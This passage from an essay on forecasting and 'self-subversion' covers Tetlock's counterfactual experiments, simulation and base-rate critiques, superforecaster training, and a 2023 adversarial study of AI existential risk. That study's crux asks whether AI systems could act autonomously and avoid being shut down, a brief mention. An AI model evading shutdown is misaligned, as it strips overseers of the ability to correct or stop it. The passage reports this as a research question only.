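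LeCompte's review describes some evidence for this from *Expert Political Judgment*. Exercises that took experts back to the conditions of the time partly corrected their memories of their own forecasts, for hedgehogs as well as foxes. The researchers could check this against the original forecasts. When experts imagined alternative histories, however, their probabilities again added up to well over one, especially among foxes. The true probability of war in October 1962 is unknown, so it's impossible to tell whether the second error has cancelled the first or overshot it. Hirschman's hiding hand had a similar problem, since it also relied on two errors happening to be the same size.

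Tetlock and Lebow's remedy is to ask both the factual and the counterfactual question and then reconcile the answers. Suppose an expert asks why the missile crisis ended peacefully, and separately why it did not end in war, and then gives peace a probability of 0.70 and war 0.49. Rescaling would turn these into 0.59 and 0.41, but it would treat both answers as inflated by the same proportion. To reconcile them, she would instead review her reasons for each. She might find that her figure for war rests on one gripping story about a submarine, or that in thinking about peace she had forgotten how little control either leader had over local commanders. Two experts could do this carefully and still disagree, but each would learn how much their answers depend on which question they are asked, which they could not learn by answering only one.

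### Simulations and base rates

The political scientist Ian Lustick thought Tetlock had become too pessimistic. In *Tetlock and Counterfactuals*, part of a 2010 symposium on the book in the journal Critical Review, Lustick argued that Tetlock had begun by trying to make counterfactual reasoning more rigorous and had ended up cataloguing the ways experts get it wrong. Lustick proposed using computer simulation instead. A researcher writes rules for how voters or governments behave, runs the program many times from slightly different starting points and counts the outcomes. If Quebec secedes in 2,000 runs out of 10,000, it stays in the other 8,000, so the probabilities automatically add up to one, and vivid paths count no more than dull ones. Simulation also gets around the problem that history happens only once.

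According to Lustick, Tetlock had considered simulation promising in theory but impractical, and doubted that it would persuade people. Caution is justified because the counts describe the program, and someone has to choose its rules. A hedgehog could write one big theory into them, and all 10,000 runs would then reflect that theory. Lustick's proposal has one clear advantage over intuition, which is that a critic who dislikes a rule can change it and run the program again. Nobody can do that with an expert's sense that Canada was close to breaking up. Tetlock answered the symposium in *Second Thoughts about Expert Political Judgment* (2010), and in the 2015 Edge seminar he still recommended that people imagine the alternatives for themselves.

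Another contributor, Buturovic (2010), drew a bleaker conclusion from the book. In *Putting political experts to the test*, she argued that experts who can't forecast even the broad range of economic growth would probably run public policy worse than dart-throwing chimps. If experts are that bad, their opinions about what would have happened without a particular assassination seem to have little value.

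Caplan (2015) disagrees in *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*. He reads Tetlock as showing that experts are overconfident about questions on which they disagree, since Tetlock deliberately left out questions that were too easy. Caplan thinks some counterfactuals are easy too, and that we can judge one with reasonable confidence if it removes a rare but powerful event, extends long-run trends from there, and stops after a decade or two. For example, he argues that the Bolsheviks would probably not have seized power if Lenin had died in early 1917, because coups like Lenin's are rare and Caplan knows of no other party that seriously considered one. But he won't guess what the world would be like if Christianity had never arisen.

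This advice is sensible and avoids much of the trouble with unpacking, because the frequency of coups doesn't depend on how many ways someone can imagine one. But Caplan doesn't always follow it. He opens by claiming that North Korea would not be a communist dictatorship if Franz Ferdinand had lived, though the North Korean state was founded 34 years after the assassination.

The rule also depends on which events one counts. Caplan thinks that without the assassination Europe would probably have stayed at peace for at least a few more years, because incidents shocking enough to start a major war are very rare. Someone who thinks the war was inevitable can point out that international crises were common before 1914, with two over Morocco and several in the Balkans in under ten years. Caplan could reply that none of those led to a general war. Both use base rates, one for crises and the other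 for crises that end in a general war, and one can't tell from the past which to extrapolate.

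## The practice among forecasters since 2005

Tetlock kept recommending self-subversion after these experiments and included it in his account of what the best forecasters do. He based this account on a series of forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. From 2010 on, thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate participants "superforecasters".

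Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, credited Hirschman and called self-subversion "an integral part" of how superforecasters think. In his example, a self-subverting liberal who dislikes Ronald Reagan grants that the Soviet Union might have survived without him, and a self-subverting conservative who admires Reagan grants that it might have fallen apart anyway.

Both concessions are hard to make. In an earlier session of the class, Tetlock described asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Reagan had never been president. Their answers followed their politics so closely that the question could have been used to test ideology. Liberals and conservatives agreed that Reagan nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have followed if he had not been president. Tetlock and Lebow's experts had also protected their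 theories when judging what would have followed from a changed event.

Tetlock's other example was fate. Lottery winners who picked their relatives' birthdays like to say that the win was meant to be. Most people, when reminded how easily they might never have met their partner, become more convinced that the relationship was fated. Superforecasters, by Tetlock's account, find this absurd and will say that they could easily have married somebody else. This may well reveal something about how people picture the past, but it is a weaker example of self-subversion than the Reagan one, because a person who never believed in fate isn't revising a belief by denying it.

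### Training, and other names for the habit

The Good Judgment Project gave some of its forecasters about an hour of training, which improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues list the project's ten guidelines in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Two come fairly close to self-subversion: forecasters should review their past failures and successes, and they should use other perspectives to catch their blind spots. Most of the rest concern different skills, such as finding base rates, using statistical models and knowing who holds power in a country.

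Salar Kamangar, a participant in the Edge class, asked which parts of the training helped most. Tetlock replied that he had only hunches. His team was trying to win a tournament, so it included whatever seemed likely to help. To measure the effect of each part, the team would have had to randomly assign forecasters to different parts of the training. That would have required a larger tournament, and the existing one was already very expensive. The 10 per cent is therefore evidence for the training as a whole, and self-subversion might account for a good deal of it or for none. Tetlock also doubted that instruction was the main source of skill in the long run. He compared forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people don't learn from a lecture on mechanics.

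The company Good Judgment, which sells forecasts and training, repeats Tetlock's passage about Hirschman on its website. But forecasters rarely use the term "self-subversion" and mostly call the habit by other names. According to Edge (2015), the project's teams had lessons in "precision questioning" and in "constructive confrontation", the businessman Andy Grove's phrase for disagreeing without being disagreeable. Both methods rely on a teammate for much of the challenge to a forecaster's views. That may be sensible, since Hirschman too needed Pollack to point out that East Germany contradicted his theory.

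The premortem is closer to self-subversion than the exercises about Canada's future, because a forecaster uses it to question her own conclusion. People who are about to start a project imagine that it has already failed and ask themselves why. A forecaster can do the same with a prediction. If she has given a government a 0.80 chance of lasting the year, she imagines that it has fallen and writes down what happened.

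The premortem carries the same risk of inflated probabilities, which matters less to a planner than to a forecaster. A planner can use the list to repair the plan, and loses little if half the entries are far-fetched. The forecaster has to decide how far below 0.80 to go, and the premortem has given her only reasons to go lower. It would help her to imagine next that the government survived, and to ask how.

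### What better forecasters write

If self-subversion is integral to good forecasting, it should show up in the reasons good forecasters give. In a 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues looked for it in two large collections of written rationales.

The first collection came from a 2019 IARPA tournament in which workers hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk made forecasts on 399 questions. After dropping very short rationales and people who had made few forecasts, the researchers had 27,507 rationales from 485 forecasters. They measured each person's accuracy against a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, so nobody got credit for choosing easy questions. The second collection came from the Good Judgment Project and held 69,263 forecasts, some by superforecasters, on 481 questions.

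A computer program scored each rationale from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which is roughly how far a writer recognizes different points of view and connects them. Tetlock's 1998 study of close calls used a version of this measure scored by human raters. He asked experts whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was, and those with a high need for closure tended to give less complex answers.

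The program also scored two kinds of complexity separately. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting considerations, which produces a lot of "howevers". Elaborative complexity means adding reasons on the same side, which produces "moreovers". One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had tested weapons in May, was not afraid to test its missiles and would probably do so again, which scored only 1.5 for integrative complexity. Another thought that North Korea might feel neglected and go back to launching missiles to get attention, but that too much attention could cause trouble with China. This forecaster concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

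Better forecasters weighed conflicting considerations more. The correlation between dialectical complexity and accuracy was 0.20 in the first collection and 0.28 in the second. Elaborative complexity, which means giving many reasons that point the same way, had a weaker correlation with accuracy in the first collection, at 0.11.

These correlations are modest. One of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and one of 0.28 for about 8 per cent. Using comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past cases that give a base rate, correlated with accuracy about as strongly in the first collection (0.18) and slightly more strongly in the second (0.32). Someone choosing forecasters by their writing therefore has reason to look for base rates at least as much as for self-doubt.

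Length is an obvious complication, because a longer rationale has more room for a "however". In the first collection, word count had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy and of more than 0.70 with each of the complexity scores. But length doesn't explain the result away. If the correlation between length and dialectical complexity was 0.75, then holding length constant would still leave a correlation of about

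(0.20 − 0.12 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.75²)) ≈ 0.17

between dialectical complexity and accuracy.

A forecaster who uses tentative words has not necessarily weighed both sides of an argument. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and found that better forecasters used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and wrote more about the past than about the present or future. Karvetski and colleagues confirmed the finding about tentative words in their first collection, where the correlation was 0.17, but not in their second, where it was 0.03. Training made forecasters more accurate but also made their writing less tentative.

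All of these findings are correlational, and good forecasters could write "however" more often for many reasons, even if doing so doesn't improve their forecasts. Someone who knows a lot about North Korea will know of facts that support different forecasts. Someone who is clever, or who takes the tournament seriously, may both write more complex rationales and forecast better.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without training. Team members were more accurate, and their writing was slightly more dialectically complex, by 0.08 points on the seven-point scale for rationales of the same length. Teams may have improved forecasts by making people argue with themselves, but teammates also share news and catch each other's mistakes, and either could have produced the gain. The analysis of the rationales also weakened the random assignment,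 because few people had written enough to qualify. The project put about 200 people in each condition in the first year, but the four groups in the analysis had between 9 and 26 members.

One result suggests that mechanically following guidelines may not help much. In the fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their written reasons followed the guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per rationale, but their accuracy rose only about half as much as it did from training.

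The study is also limited as evidence about self-subversion because Karvetski and colleagues used only the first rationale each person wrote on a question. They wanted to see how people approach a fresh problem, and at that point a forecaster has no published view to defend. Self-subversion starts later, for example when a forecaster who has told her teammates that North Korea will launch begins looking for signs that it won't. The rationales people wrote when they updated their forecasts would be a better place to look for it.

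### Asking in advance what would change a forecast

Rosenberg and colleagues, whose 2025 article on disputes about AI risk reported little agreement, came closer to this second stage. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who already disagreed strongly about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse humanity never recovers from. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and the other two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists recommended by the study's funder and the effective altruism community.

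For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. Each participant therefore had to say in advance which evidence would count against their own view, and by how much.

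An example that accompanies the study shows why this is demanding. A concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance. She finds a crux that she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of coming true, and says that her forecast would then drop to 6.2 per cent. If so, she also has to accept that it will rise to 29.7 per cent if the crux doesn't come true, because her forecast today must equal the average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is:

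0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A forecaster who follows this rule cannot expect to grow more confident whatever happens. Tetlock's experts on the Soviet Union had in effect done so.

The participants' forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

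The cruxes were not much more powerful. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR would find before 2030 that AI systems could act autonomously and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so their disagreement seems to have come from different starting points rather than misunderstanding. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what has tended to happen to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. Their forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, counting severe harms short of extinction, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. A question about 2030 does little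 to settle which starting point is right for 2100.

The participants had heard arguments but little new evidence, and someone who has already considered the other side's arguments has no reason to change their forecast after hearing them again. It would therefore be too harsh to call this a failure of self-subversion. Still, one group's final median was more than 150 times the other's, so at least one group must have been badly wrong about the risk, and the superforecasters' supposed talent for doubting themselves did little to show which. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found the same outcome in an earlier and larger tournament. Superforecasters and specialists barely changed each other's forecasts in four months of discussion, although the organizers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments.

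Scholars who run joint studies with their opponents, known as adversarial collaborations, report somewhat more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) asked such scholars whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent described some change and 24 per cent none, while about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. One reported having learned "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does, which is much how Hirschman described his own revisions. The scholars were judging their own open-mindedness, so their accounts are probably flattering. But they had new data to respond to, which the people arguing about 2100 mostly lacked.

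### A public change of mind

Forecasters also revise their views in public without any organizer asking them to. A recent example is *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, would probably have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

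AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason the forecast changed. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but about a month before the essay, one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel considered the objection that these systems excel at settling well-defined questions but have shown little ability to ask deep new ones. He replied that AI research needs deep questions less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly wants to know which changes make a model train faster or perform better. Patel also cited METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before.

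The revision went against a position that Patel had defended in public. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a follow-up eleven days later, Patel recalled arguing for a year and a half that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. Patel still believes that, and still thinks it wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. As Hirschman did with East Germany, Patel kept the older argument but narrowed its scope. Patel no longer sees it as a reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence, since AI research may need the missing abilities less than other work does. The follow-up also discussed readers' objections to the new view, many of which Patel found compelling.

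Revising the forecast did not in itself make it more accurate. Patel may have changed it too much in response to a few spectacular months in mathematics, whereas Tetlock's hedgehogs changed theirs too little after their failures. But the new forecast has a date, so anyone will be able to check it by the end of 2030.
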